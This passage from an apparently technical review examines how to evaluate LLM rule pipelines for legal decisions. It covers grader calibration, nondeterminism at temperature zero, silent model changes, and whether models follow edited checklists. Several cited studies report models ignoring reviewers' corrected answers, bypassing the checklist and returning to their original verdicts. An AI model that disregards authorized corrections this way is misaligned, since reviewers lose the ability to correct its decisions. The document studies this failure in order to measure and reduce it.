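Truth, support and completeness all compare the rationale with a reference standard, and the standard may be wrong. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found this in two older datasets of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In one, 3,549 training cases carried the label "no violation", but the court had actually found no violation in only 652. Most of the others were inadmissible, which means that the court never decided whether a violation had occurred. The mistake arose because a program had assigned labels by searching for words such as "violation". Researchers who used that dataset would have marked some correct verdicts as wrong and some wrong ones as correct. (The reference scenarios for MedDEx, the cancer pipeline, also came from keyword searches.)

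Courts and clinics rarely record labels for individual steps, so these are harder to get than labels for verdicts. Lee and colleagues took theirs from the judges' written reasoning, a highly authoritative source, but a rationale gets no credit for a sound argument that the court did not discuss. For *RuleWeaver*, a language model wrote the scenarios and the reference reasoning, and people then inspected them.

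Sometimes the standard doesn't make clear whether it is judging the conclusion or the reasoning. In nine of Ekekezie's ten scenarios, one version of the criticism reaches the right conclusion through contradictory reasoning. It denies that 15 mg is the previous dose, then in the next sentence cites the form as showing that it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the right dose was 20 mg but called the criticism incorrect because its reasoning was muddled. The study counted this verdict as wrong, though a careful human reviewer might have reached it too.

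Namazov and colleagues then asked whether lawyers would accept the rationales that software extracts from a classifier. Their classifier read the facts of a case and predicted whether the court would find a violation. Two extraction methods, MaRC and ISR, picked out the passages that mattered most to the prediction. One automatic test measured how confident the classifier remained when it saw only those passages, and a second measured how far its confidence fell when they were removed. Higher scores are better on both. MaRC scored 0.61 on the first test and 0.78 on the second, while randomly chosen words scored 0.25 and 0.45. ISR did little better than random words on the first test (0.28) but did well on the second (0.62).

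For ten cases in which the court had found a violation, a legal expert judged whether the passages from ISR and MaRC supported that outcome and whether they were sufficient to reach it. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine cases and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on", or clauses that broke off just before the important word. Another expert had chosen fewer, longer passages by hand from the same cases. These were mostly whole paragraphs that kept the order of events, and they were far more sufficient even though they contained fewer words overall than MaRC's.

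The fragments may well have influenced the classifier, but that does not show that they justify its verdict. The study used one expert and ten cases, too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the fragments it prints are so plainly inadequate that a second expert would be unlikely to accept them. Judging subtler rationales requires more agreement about the standard. Four legal experts worked through twelve pilot decisions to settle the guidelines, including what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion.

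### When a model can grade rationales

The expert work on those ten cases cost thousands of euros, which explains the appeal of using a language model as the grader. Namazov and colleagues tried three open-weight models on the same 30 sets of passages and measured agreement with the expert by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The correction matters when most rationales fail. If two graders each reject 80% of rationales at random, they agree 68% of the time, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

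The best result for sufficiency was 0.40, from Llama 3.1 70B, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The best result for support was 0.29, with an interval that included zero. The researchers conclude that such models are not yet reliable judges of legal rationales. That conclusion is fair for the three models tested, which date from 2023 and 2024, but the results don't show whether current models are reliable.

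Lee and colleagues had better results with a different method. They gave graders a list of issues, along with the court's conclusion on each, and had them check the issues one by one. Two groups of lawyers agreed at 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, while a 4-billion-parameter model reached only 0.20. When graders gave one overall score from 0 to 10, they agreed with each other less, even though they could see the whole judgment. The two studies used different models and cases, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that graders are better at matching a narrow answer to a written reference than at deciding whether a rationale is good. Rule pipelines suit this approach because they already divide the decision into narrow questions.

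Some graders are too lenient and others are too strict. The model that Lee and colleagues examined closely was too lenient, accepting legal concepts that merely resembled the right one. The grader in the planted-error study was too strict. It agreed with a human annotator on 110 of 120 rationales, and in all ten disagreements it rejected an explanation that the human accepted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a lower bound. That claim is a little too strong, because the sample contained only 42 explanations that the grader had accepted, and finding no mistakes among them is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7% for accepted explanations. The annotator could also see the grader's decisions, which tends to inflate agreement.

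If the error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Let q₁ be the probability that the grader accepts a good rationale, and q₀ the probability that it rejects a bad one. If θ is the true share of good rationales, the grader accepts a share p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using a human-labelled calibration set to estimate q₁, the probability that a grader accepts a correct rationale, and q₀, the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. In one of its examples, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. If a grader with these values accepts 66% of one pipeline's rationales and 84% of another's, the true shares of correct rationales are 60% and 90%. The raw scores overrate the weaker pipeline and underrate the stronger one, which reduces the difference between them from 30 points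 to 18.

The correction is unreliable for a poor grader because q₁ + q₀ − 1 is then close to zero, so small errors in the estimates produce large errors in θ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a tester comparing two models should not assume the grader is equally accurate on both. Within a pipeline, a grader may also be excellent on one question, such as "made out of court", and lenient on another, such as the purpose of the evidence, so each question needs its own calibration sample.

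Correlations are weaker evidence that a grader works. In the *RuleWeaver* study, the grader's total scores had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 with human scores, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 between humans. A grader that scored every answer exactly ten points too high would still have a perfect correlation, and agreement on totals does not show that the grader judged any particular rule correctly.

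Testers without any labels sometimes use proxies. *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* (Yoo, Zhang and Cao, 2025) averages three of them: how similar a model's rationales are when it explains the same patent several times, how closely a rationale resembles the definition of the class, and how plausible another model rates it. The average correlated at 0.685 with expert judgements. It is useful for deciding which rationales a person should read first, but it can't establish correctness, because a model that makes the same mistake every time gets the top score for consistency, and a rationale that paraphrases the class definition will resemble it whatever the patent describes.

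A direct way to test a grader is to give it rationales known to be bad. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes such a test, in which a model writes a correct answer with a deliberately false explanation and a grader has to detect the falsehood. For Arthur's remark, the tester could pair "not hearsay" with the explanation that Mary did not rob the bank, and a grader that accepted this would be checking only the verdict.

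The set of bad rationales should include some with a condition missing, since omissions are the hardest defect to detect. On Li and colleagues' hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right answer 92.4% of the time when the wrong answer contained an invented fact, but only 59.2% of the time when the wrong answer lacked a necessary limitation. Six of the ten disagreements between their grader and the annotator also concerned omissions. To check completeness, a domain expert should therefore list what each case requires, and the model should only compare the rationale with that list.

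## Measuring whether a decision can be repeated

Even a correct rationale is of limited use to an auditor if the pipeline would give a different one tomorrow. An auditor can repeat a decision in three ways:

- Replaying means running the stored rules on the stored answers. Only code runs, so a different verdict points to a bug, the wrong version of the rules or a damaged record.
- Rerunning means sending the original text through the whole pipeline again, with fresh model calls. This tests whether the model still gives the same answers.
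- Rewording means changing the phrasing of the case but not the facts, then running the pipeline on the new text. This tests whether the answers depend on the facts or on the phrasing.

Martin's case will replay exactly for years, even after the provider has withdrawn the model. A rerun could fail if the model now outputs "no" for the purpose question. A reworded version could fail before any model call, because the code that splits the text requires it to open with "On the issue of".

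### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. When software picks tokens at random, a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

In practice, a language model often gives different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

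The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A language model's calculations contain a huge number of such sums.

Researchers disagree about what changes the order of addition between runs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on a GPU, the type of processor that usually runs these models. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results. It attributes the variation to servers processing requests from different users in batches, because the size of a batch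 affects how the software divides up each sum. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see, so the replies seem to them to vary at random. When the lab used software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

That is strong evidence about batching, but results can vary for other reasons. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that a standard software component for Nvidia GPUs gave varying results even when a request ran alone. In one case the score for a token fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which let a competing token overtake it, and the rest of the text diverged. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines another cause that is also independent of batching. Servers often save their calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. Rule pipelines are likely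 to trigger this reuse because they send the same definitions with every case.

A small change in a score alters the answer only if two tokens are nearly tied. In the earlier example of an unclear purpose, masking left "yes" twice as likely as "no", so their scores differed by ln 2, or about 0.69. A shift of 0.125 would not reverse their order. Qi and colleagues also tested 188 requests for function calls, which are structured commands to other software. Changing only the other requests in the batch altered the output for two of the 188. Short answers from a fixed list should therefore be fairly stable at temperature zero.

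When a model reasons freely before answering, rounding has many more chances to change the answer, because one different token can change the rest of the text. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, compared with 1.71 points for a model of similar size without long reasoning. Both figures fell to zero with 32-bit numbers. The competition set has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the reasoning model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Still, following Ray's advice to "reason free, constrain late" may make a pipeline's answers more accurate but less repeatable.

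### What an operator can control

A seed is a number that fixes the random draws. OpenAI introduced one in 2023 on a "best effort" basis, along with a fingerprint that changes when the company changes its server configuration. Microsoft warns that replies can still vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls randomness in sampling but not numerical differences between runs.

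Some newer services offer less control. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature can fail with an error, and users cannot switch off reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5. Operators can't follow the usual advice to set the temperature to zero if the model rejects that setting.

Operators who run an open-weight model themselves can also use serving software with a batch-invariant mode, which is meant to give a request the same result whatever else is in its batch. vLLM, a widely used serving program, has such a mode, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar one for SGLang, another serving program.

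These modes are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a batch of work took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. *LLM-42* (2026) found that if one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower software, and total output fell by 56%. Qi and colleagues reduce the slowdown by fixing the calculation only for chosen requests. One version of their method added less than 1% to processing time compared with ordinary batching, but it guarantees identical results only for the same hardware, software and batch size.

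The modes also fail in some cases. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Vosti* by comparing the scores a model gave every possible next token. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B and the same settings, the scores matched exactly in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, and in none of the 90 where the server split the prompt into pieces of different sizes. This is a very strict test, since most tiny score differences leave the answer unchanged. Qin and colleagues then built a serving program with a computer-checked proof of repeatability, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A pipeline that calls a commercial model over the internet can't use any of these fixes unless the provider adopts them.

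### Agreement over repeated runs

Suppose an auditor runs the pipeline n times on one case, and mⱼ of those runs give result j. The agreement is the share of pairs of runs that have the same result:

A = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If the model answers "yes" to the purpose question in nine runs out of ten and "no" in the other, the agreement is (9 × 8) / (10 × 9), or 80%. The auditor can calculate this for the verdict, for each intermediate answer and for the whole trace, where two runs agree only if all their answers match. Free-text reasons are best left out of the comparison, because their wording can change even when their meaning doesn't. An auditor interested in one past decision can use a simpler measure, the share of reruns that match the original.

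A whole trace repeats less often than its individual steps. If each of the three hearsay calls repeats its original answer in 98% of reruns, and the calls vary independently, all three repeat in 94.1% of reruns (0.98³). With twenty such calls, all twenty would repeat in 66.8%.

The verdict can stay the same when the answers behind it change, just as it can be right when some of them are wrong. In Martin's case, any changed answer alters the verdict, so the verdict repeats 94.1% of the time, as often as the rationale does. For the bystander's remark offered to prove consciousness, the verdict changes only if the one "no" becomes a "yes" and the other answers stay the same, so it repeats 98.1% of the time. For the umbrellas, with two "no" answers, the verdict repeats 99.96% of the time, although the rationale still changes in about one rerun in seventeen.

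An average can also hide which cases vary. A model call that repeats its answer 98% of the time might have a 2% chance of changing its answer on every case, or it might never change its answer on 96% of cases and be equally likely to give either answer on the other 4%. The second pattern is worse for the people in that 4% but easier to manage, because a few reruns will find most of those cases and a person can decide them.

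A few matching reruns are weak evidence that the result in any single case can be repeated. If n reruns all match the original, the chance that the next one won't could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. That is 26% after ten reruns and 3% after a hundred.

### A system with no variation

*Deterministic Execution Frameworks for Hybrid Symbolic–Probabilistic Computational Pipelines* (Guntupalli, 2026), presented at the ICCS 2026 conference, reports perfect repeatability for a system that looks for risky clauses in contracts. The main result was no variation across 115 documents and 100 repeated runs. The stress test described in detail also found no variation, but it was smaller, with 15 documents and 20 runs of each.

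The decisions repeat because the model plays no part in them. Twenty-five rules search the contract for fixed text patterns, and code decides which findings to report. A language model writes an explanation of the findings only afterward. Almost any ordinary program would pass this test. When Guntupalli requested explanations of the same findings twice, the wording differed every time, even at temperature zero. In a rule pipeline that uses a model to answer questions about the text, this kind of variation occurs before the rules are applied, so the decision is no longer guaranteed to repeat.

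The comparisons with a language model also do not show how often the model would have changed its verdict. In one, the model's repeatability was 0%, with an average of 18.3 different outputs in 20 runs. But these were whole free-text outputs, so two runs that found the same clauses and described them differently counted as a failure. Two other comparisons used a fixed format, but at a temperature of 0.7, which makes variation likely.

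On 85 synthetic contracts, the rule-based system raised 14 false alarms and missed 5 clauses. Two of the misses were in employment contracts, where the rules apparently didn't cover the wording used for lawyers' fees. The system will miss those two clauses on every run.

### Errors that repeat, and models that change

Simpson and colleagues found that a language model repeated its mistakes almost as reliably. All three researchers are affiliated with Aethis, which develops the rule engine they compare with language models, but they have published their scenarios and results for others to check.

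The researchers wrote 225 scenarios: 99 about two requirements for British citizenship, 68 about an invented law on spacecraft crews and 58 about construction insurance. The models received the rules and the facts of each case as labelled fields, so the test covers the step that code handles in a rule pipeline. The engine scored 100%, but this result is not very informative because the reference answers came from the same written rules that the engine runs.

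The models had little trouble with the citizenship rules, apart from the smallest one. The spacecraft law was harder because its exceptions have exceptions. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, unless they are 60 or older. That exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions, but anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt whatever their age or mission:

meets the requirement = (500 hours AND licence) OR (aged 60 or over AND NOT orbital) OR 1,000 hours

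A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant in every run. It got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. Simpson and colleagues ran the other seven ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong.

They conclude that the model's chance of a correct answer was at most 4.19% per attempt, using the formula above with n = 70. This treats the trials as 70 independent attempts with the same chance of success, but they were ten attempts at each of seven scenarios, all chosen because the model had already failed them. Ten failures on any one scenario are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% on that scenario. The errors were clearly systematic, but the 4.19% limit is not very meaningful.

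In April they repeated the tests with the same prompt and the same model names.

| Model and task | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 (the same 58 and 16 new ones) |

Simpson and colleagues attribute the differences to unannounced changes in the models. Chance could explain Sonnet's two extra errors, but it is a poor explanation for Opus, which had failed the same scenarios ten times out of ten. The testing software is another possible cause. The researchers had already raised GPT-5.3's score on 11 insurance scenarios from 3 to 7 after finding that their software cut off some replies. They also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4's reasoning settings that they couldn't reproduce. They never retested GPT-5.3, because OpenAI had removed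 it by April.

That same month, Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported weeks of complaints from users that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse. Anthropic denied making any changes to divert computing power to other projects. The spacecraft scores improved instead, so other people's impressions of a model are a poor substitute for testing it on the pipeline's own questions. An operator can regularly rerun a set of cases with known answers, but only while the model is available. Anthropic gave two months' notice when it scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026.

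Changing a model cannot affect the engine's decisions when the facts are already structured, but it can when the model extracts the facts from free text. Simpson and colleagues tested the engine with extracted facts on 949 cases from nine *LegalBench* tasks. On hearsay, the engine got 45 of 47 cases right using facts extracted by Sonnet 4.6, compared with 35 when Sonnet answered directly. However, the researchers had seen those 47 cases while refining their instructions. On the six tasks they picked at random, the engine's lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant.

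### When the wording changes

Simpson and colleagues also tried to correct Opus's errors with an enhanced prompt that told it to consider each exemption separately and warned it about exceptions to exceptions. The number of eligible applicants it rejected fell from seven to four. But it also accepted 20 ineligible applicants, up from none, including some with 499 hours when the law required 500. Its score fell from 61 to 44 out of 68.

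A second run of the enhanced prompt produced the same totals, 4 wrong rejections and 20 wrong acceptances, but some of the errors were on different scenarios. Comparing only the totals would make the decisions look perfectly repeatable, so agreement has to be measured case by case.

Even including solved examples in a prompt can change many of a model's answers. On 154 contract clauses, GPT-5.4 got 53.9% right with examples in the prompt and 92.9% right without them. With the examples, it answered "yes" to almost every clause. An operator who edits a prompt should therefore test the pipeline as if it were new.

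These experiments changed the instructions but kept the case the same. Simpson and colleagues cite earlier work in which renaming things in mathematics problems, or adding irrelevant clauses, made models less accurate. The equivalent test for hearsay would be to rename Martin and James, or add an irrelevant detail such as the weather, and measure how often each answer stays the same.

### Repeatability without correctness

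A good score on repeatability does not guarantee a good score on correctness, or the reverse. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of answering correctly each time, whatever the case. Its accuracy is 90%, and two runs agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A second model that always gives the same answer to the same case, and is right in 90% of cases, has the same accuracy but 100% agreement. A third model that always answers "no" also has 100% agreement, however often "no" is wrong. Qin and colleagues likewise note that a serving program can meet their definition of determinism while its output is wrong.

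If two runs give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Taking the majority of three independent runs would raise the first model's accuracy from 90% to 97.2%, but it would not improve the second model's accuracy or change the result for the 59-year-old whom Opus rejected every time.

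## Measuring whether edits change the verdict as intended

To fix a mistake that a pipeline makes on every run, someone has to edit an answer, a rule or a prompt, then check whether the edit had the intended effect and no others.

### Three kinds of edit

A reviewer can correct a recorded answer in one case, the policy owner can change a rule, and the prompt maintainer can reword a definition that a model call uses. These edits affect different numbers of cases, so each kind needs its own regression test, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work.

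| Edit | Intended effect | Possible side effects | Regression test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an answer | the verdict that the rule gives for the corrected answers | other answers in the same case may no longer fit | change each answer in turn and compare the verdict with the rule |
| Change a rule | new verdicts in the cases the policy change covers | new verdicts in other cases | run the old and new rules on all stored answers and review every difference |
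| Reword a definition | new answers where the old wording misled the model | new answers in any case at all | put both wordings to the model on cases with known answers, more than once |

Two measures apply to all three edits. For each test case, let v be the verdict before the edit, v′ the verdict after it, and w the verdict the case should have after it.

- Effect is the share of cases with w ≠ v in which v′ = w.
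- Spillover is the share of cases with w = v in which v′ ≠ v.

A perfect edit has an effect of 100% and a spillover of 0%. If the edit rewords a definition, the tester can compare answers instead of verdicts.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a system responds to corrections. The hearsay rule has eight combinations of answers, and a reviewer can change any one of three answers in each, which makes 24 possible corrections. Only six should change the verdict, three from "hearsay" to "not hearsay" and three the other way. A system that ignored every correction would still give the right verdict in the other 18 tests, or 75%, even though the measured effect of the corrections would be zero.

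### Why code makes a correction exact

Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" to the purpose question about the conscious bystander, and the pipeline returns "hearsay". A lawyer changes the answer to "no". If code decides, the new verdict is

v′ = R(a′)

where R is the rule executor and a′ is the corrected set of answers. Nothing else goes into the calculation, so the verdict must become "not hearsay". A tester can run all 24 corrections in a fraction of a second without calling a model.

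If a model gives the verdict, it becomes

v′ = M(x, a′)

where x is the text of the case. The model M receives the lawyer's correction together with the same testimony that led it to answer "yes" in the first place. It may follow the correction. But it may also judge the case from the testimony again, or try to apply the rule and get it wrong. Only testing can show how often each of these happens.

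If a reviewer changes "asserts something" to "no" but leaves the purpose answer at "yes", the trace contains an impossible combination of answers, which code can flag. If two answers are wrong, correcting only one can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one.

The test needs some care when a model gives the verdict. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts an edit to a step only if it leaves the problem and all other steps unchanged and does not reveal the expected result. Changing the purpose answer to "no" meets this standard, but changing it to "no, so this is not hearsay" does not, because the model could copy the verdict without using the rule.

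### Twelve models and their edited checklists

Somov and colleagues tested how reliably models follow edited intermediate answers. They used four benchmarks in which a fixed function C computes the decision from those answers, so every edit leads to exactly one correct decision.

| Benchmark | Task | Intermediate answers | Edit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | grade a student's chemistry answer | true-or-false rubric with 6–8 items | flip items | 1,233 |
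| AVeriTeC | decide whether a claim is supported or refuted | yes-or-no answers to 1–7 questions | flip answers | 178 |
| TabFact | decide whether a table supports a statement | a query to run on the table | swap columns or operators | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | predict what a short Python function returns | the value of each variable at each step | change a value | 788 |

The twelve open-weight models had between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. They ran at temperature zero, with reasoning mode switched off for the Qwen 3 models. Each model first produced its intermediate answers m̂ and a decision ŷ. The researchers then corrected the answers if they were wrong (a "correction") or introduced an error if they were right (a "counterfactual edit"). They placed the edited answers m* at the start of the model's reply, followed by words such as "Final grade", so the model had to give a new decision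 ŷ* immediately. The original text stayed in the prompt.

In one chemistry case, Qwen 3 8B marked seven of eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one item to false, the model correctly lowered the grade to 6. In another case, it gave a 6 to a much weaker answer, then a 2 when given a corrected rubric with two true items. Somov and colleagues write that the original 6 followed from the model's own rubric, but the model had marked only four items true, so its grade did not match its rubric even before the correction.

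The researchers count such mismatches with a measure of self-consistency:

F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m̂ᵢ) = ŷᵢ]

This is the share of the N cases in which the model's decision matches its own answers. Strong faithfulness also requires the new decision to match the edited answers:

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m̂ᵢ) = ŷᵢ and C(mᵢ*) = ŷᵢ*]

The table gives percentages averaged over the twelve models. The "after edit" column counts decisions that match the edited answers, whether or not the original decision was consistent.

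| Benchmark | Self-consistency | After edit | Strong faithfulness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63 | 58 | 46 | 18 |
| AVeriTeC | 70 | 55 | 46 | 24 |
| TabFact | 29 | 48 | 22 | 7 |
| CRUXEval | 46 | 30 | 23 | 24 |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap between self-consistency and strong faithfulness of about 18 to 23 points on every benchmark except TabFact. This range matches the averages calculated without the largest model, which had a gap of 58 points on CRUXEval. They interpret the gap as a sign that models appear consistent but ignore edits.

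The gap between self-consistency and strong faithfulness is not a clean measure of whether a model treats edited answers differently from its own, because strong faithfulness adds a second condition and so can never exceed self-consistency. A model that applied the rule correctly 60% of the time, whether or not the answers had been edited, would score 60% on self-consistency and 36% on strong faithfulness if its errors were independent, a gap of 24 points.

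Comparing self-consistency with the "after edit" column avoids this problem. Consistency fell by about 15 points on AVeriTeC and 16 on CRUXEval, which is good evidence that models often disregarded the edits. It fell by only about 6 points on RiceChem and rose by 19 on TabFact. The "after edit" column also matters most to a reviewer. In that column, the decision matched the edited answers in only 30% to 58% of cases on average.

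The models generally followed counterfactual edits more reliably than corrections. This may be partly because only cases that a model had already got wrong received corrections, so these were probably harder, and because a correction could change several answers at once. The difference is still a problem for reviewers, who mostly correct mistakes.

### Instructions, training and tools

The researchers tried telling the models to trust the edited answers. In the most forceful version of the prompt, they called the checklist "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told models to follow it even against common sense. Average strong faithfulness rose from 46% to 48% on RiceChem and from 46% to 51% on AVeriTeC.

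Some individual results differ greatly from these averages. On AVeriTeC, the forceful prompt raised strong faithfulness from 50% to 76% for Qwen 3 32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama 3.1 70B, but lowered it from 31% to 21% for Qwen 3 8B. The largest model's accuracy on AVeriTeC fell from 40% to zero. Even random guessing between the task's two possible verdicts would get some right, so the scoring software probably couldn't read the model's replies. Somov and colleagues conclude that stronger instructions help little, which is true on average but understates the effect on some of the larger models.

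They also trained two models on pairs of replies to prefer the one that followed an edit over the one that ignored it. Strong faithfulness on RiceChem rose from 52% to 73% for Qwen 3 8B, but only from 27% to 29% for Llama 3.1 8B. On AVeriTeC, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its self-consistency from 72% to 93%, but did not make it easier to correct, as its strong faithfulness slipped from 31% to 29%.

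The most effective change was to have the model pass its answers to a program, or tool, that computes the decision. Across eight models, the gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and benchmark. The main exceptions on RiceChem were Gemma 2 2B and Falcon 3 3B, two small models that had trouble writing the rubric into the tool call. Their gaps were 26 and 18 points. The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is unclear, because the paper reports a gap without the tool of 63 points for Qwen 3 8B in this comparison but 41 points in its main results. Both figures are far above the gap of 3 points or less with the tool.

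A small gap doesn't by itself mean a system works. Llama 3.2 3B had no gap on TabFact even without a tool, because its decisions never matched its own queries. Average accuracy also fell when models used the tool, from 49% to 28% on TabFact and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. Some of this loss may come from malformed calls. But the tool also prevents a model from reaching the right decision when its checklist is wrong, which models could sometimes do without the tool.

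In a rule pipeline, the rule executor reads the recorded answers directly, so the model doesn't have to copy them as it would with the tool.

### Bypassing the checklist or miscalculating from it

Somov and colleagues offer two explanations for ignored edits. A model may bypass the checklist and base its decision on the original text, or it may use the checklist but make a mistake in the calculation.

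Bypassing fits the CRUXEval results best. The largest Qwen model's answer matched its own record of the variables in 74% of cases but matched the edited record in only 17%. The function was still in the prompt, and a model that is good at code can work out the result from it directly. Models could also have bypassed the checklist on AVeriTeC, since they judged 82% of claims correctly without it and only 59% with it. The RiceChem results look more like calculation errors. The model had to count the true items without writing anything down, and larger models generally did this better.

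The researchers conclude that the problem is largely one of calculation, because the gap nearly disappears when a tool does the calculating. But using the tool also prevents the model from answering from the text, so the gap should close under either explanation. Somov and colleagues use the same result as evidence of bypassing on CRUXEval and of miscalculation elsewhere. A better test would give the model the edited checklist without the original text. If the model still got the decision wrong, miscalculation would be the cause. If it now got the decision right, the text had been causing it to depart from the checklist.

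A third possibility on AVeriTeC is that some models followed a reasonable rule that differed from the researchers' rule. The instructions call for a verdict "based on the filled checklist" but do not explain how to combine the answers, so the model has to infer the rule from solved examples.

### Models that reason before they answer

All these results come from models that had to decide immediately. A model that reasons first could count the rubric items in writing, but it could also generate reasons not to follow an edit.

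Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested twelve open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen 3 8B and 32B with reasoning switched on. They inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. An output counted as faithful only if the inserted argument changed the model's conclusion or answer, and the output either kept to one line of argument or explicitly marked any departure from it. About half of the outputs (49.7%) failed, often because the model returned to its original answer without pointing out any flaw. The share of faithful outputs was 73% for Qwen 3 32B, 42% for Qwen 3 8B and 28% for gpt-oss-120b. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning that rewards right answers after training on examples lowered this share by 10 to 14 percentage points.

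This standard differs from a reviewer's. A model passes if it follows the planted argument to a wrong answer, but fails if it openly refutes the argument and keeps its original answer, even though most users would welcome the refutation. It fails because the formula requires a change in its conclusion or answer. The failure rate therefore does not show how often a reasoning model would reject a lawyer's correction.

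Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in one step of a chain of reasoning that had led to a correct answer, then had the model continue. Gemma 2 9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. Two human annotators put the last figure closer to 24% in a random sample, but the order of the three stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained in reasoning, followed the error in 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases respectively.

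Resisting a planted error is useful when the error is an accident, but it is a problem when the edit is authorized, because the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. The results also suggest that a model is most likely to disregard an edit on cases that are easy for it. If it is confident that the conscious bystander's remark is hearsay, changing the purpose answer may not change the verdict.

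Neither study covers the strongest current models. Han and colleagues explain that providers of closed models often check whether the reasoning has been altered, so an edited version may not run. When they put the inserted reasoning into the conversation instead, models often treated it as the user's writing. An operator can still test a closed model by putting a corrected checklist in an ordinary prompt, which is how a reviewer's correction would usually reach the model.

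### Labels that already contain the answer

Some pipelines ask the model to describe the situation before it chooses an action, in the hope that the description will guide the choice. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, tested this with an assistant that keeps notes about a user. For each new task, the assistant must decide whether to use a stored note, ignore it, update it or ask the user. In its description, the assistant labels the note's state as active, irrelevant, superseded or insufficient.

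The test has 160 synthetic cases in 40 families of four. Cases in a family have the same task and differ only in their notes, so that each of the four actions is correct in exactly one case. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an action | 44.0 | 54.8 |
| See definitions of the states, then choose an action | 53.1 | 59.8 |
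| See the definitions, name the state, then choose an action | 44.6 | 58.1 |

Compared with the plain prompt, showing the definitions added 9.2 points for Llama and 5.0 for GPT-OSS, and both gains were statistically significant. Showing the definitions and also asking for the state added 0.6 and 3.3 points, and neither gain was significant. Having to name the state seems to have cancelled almost all of the definitions' benefit for Llama.

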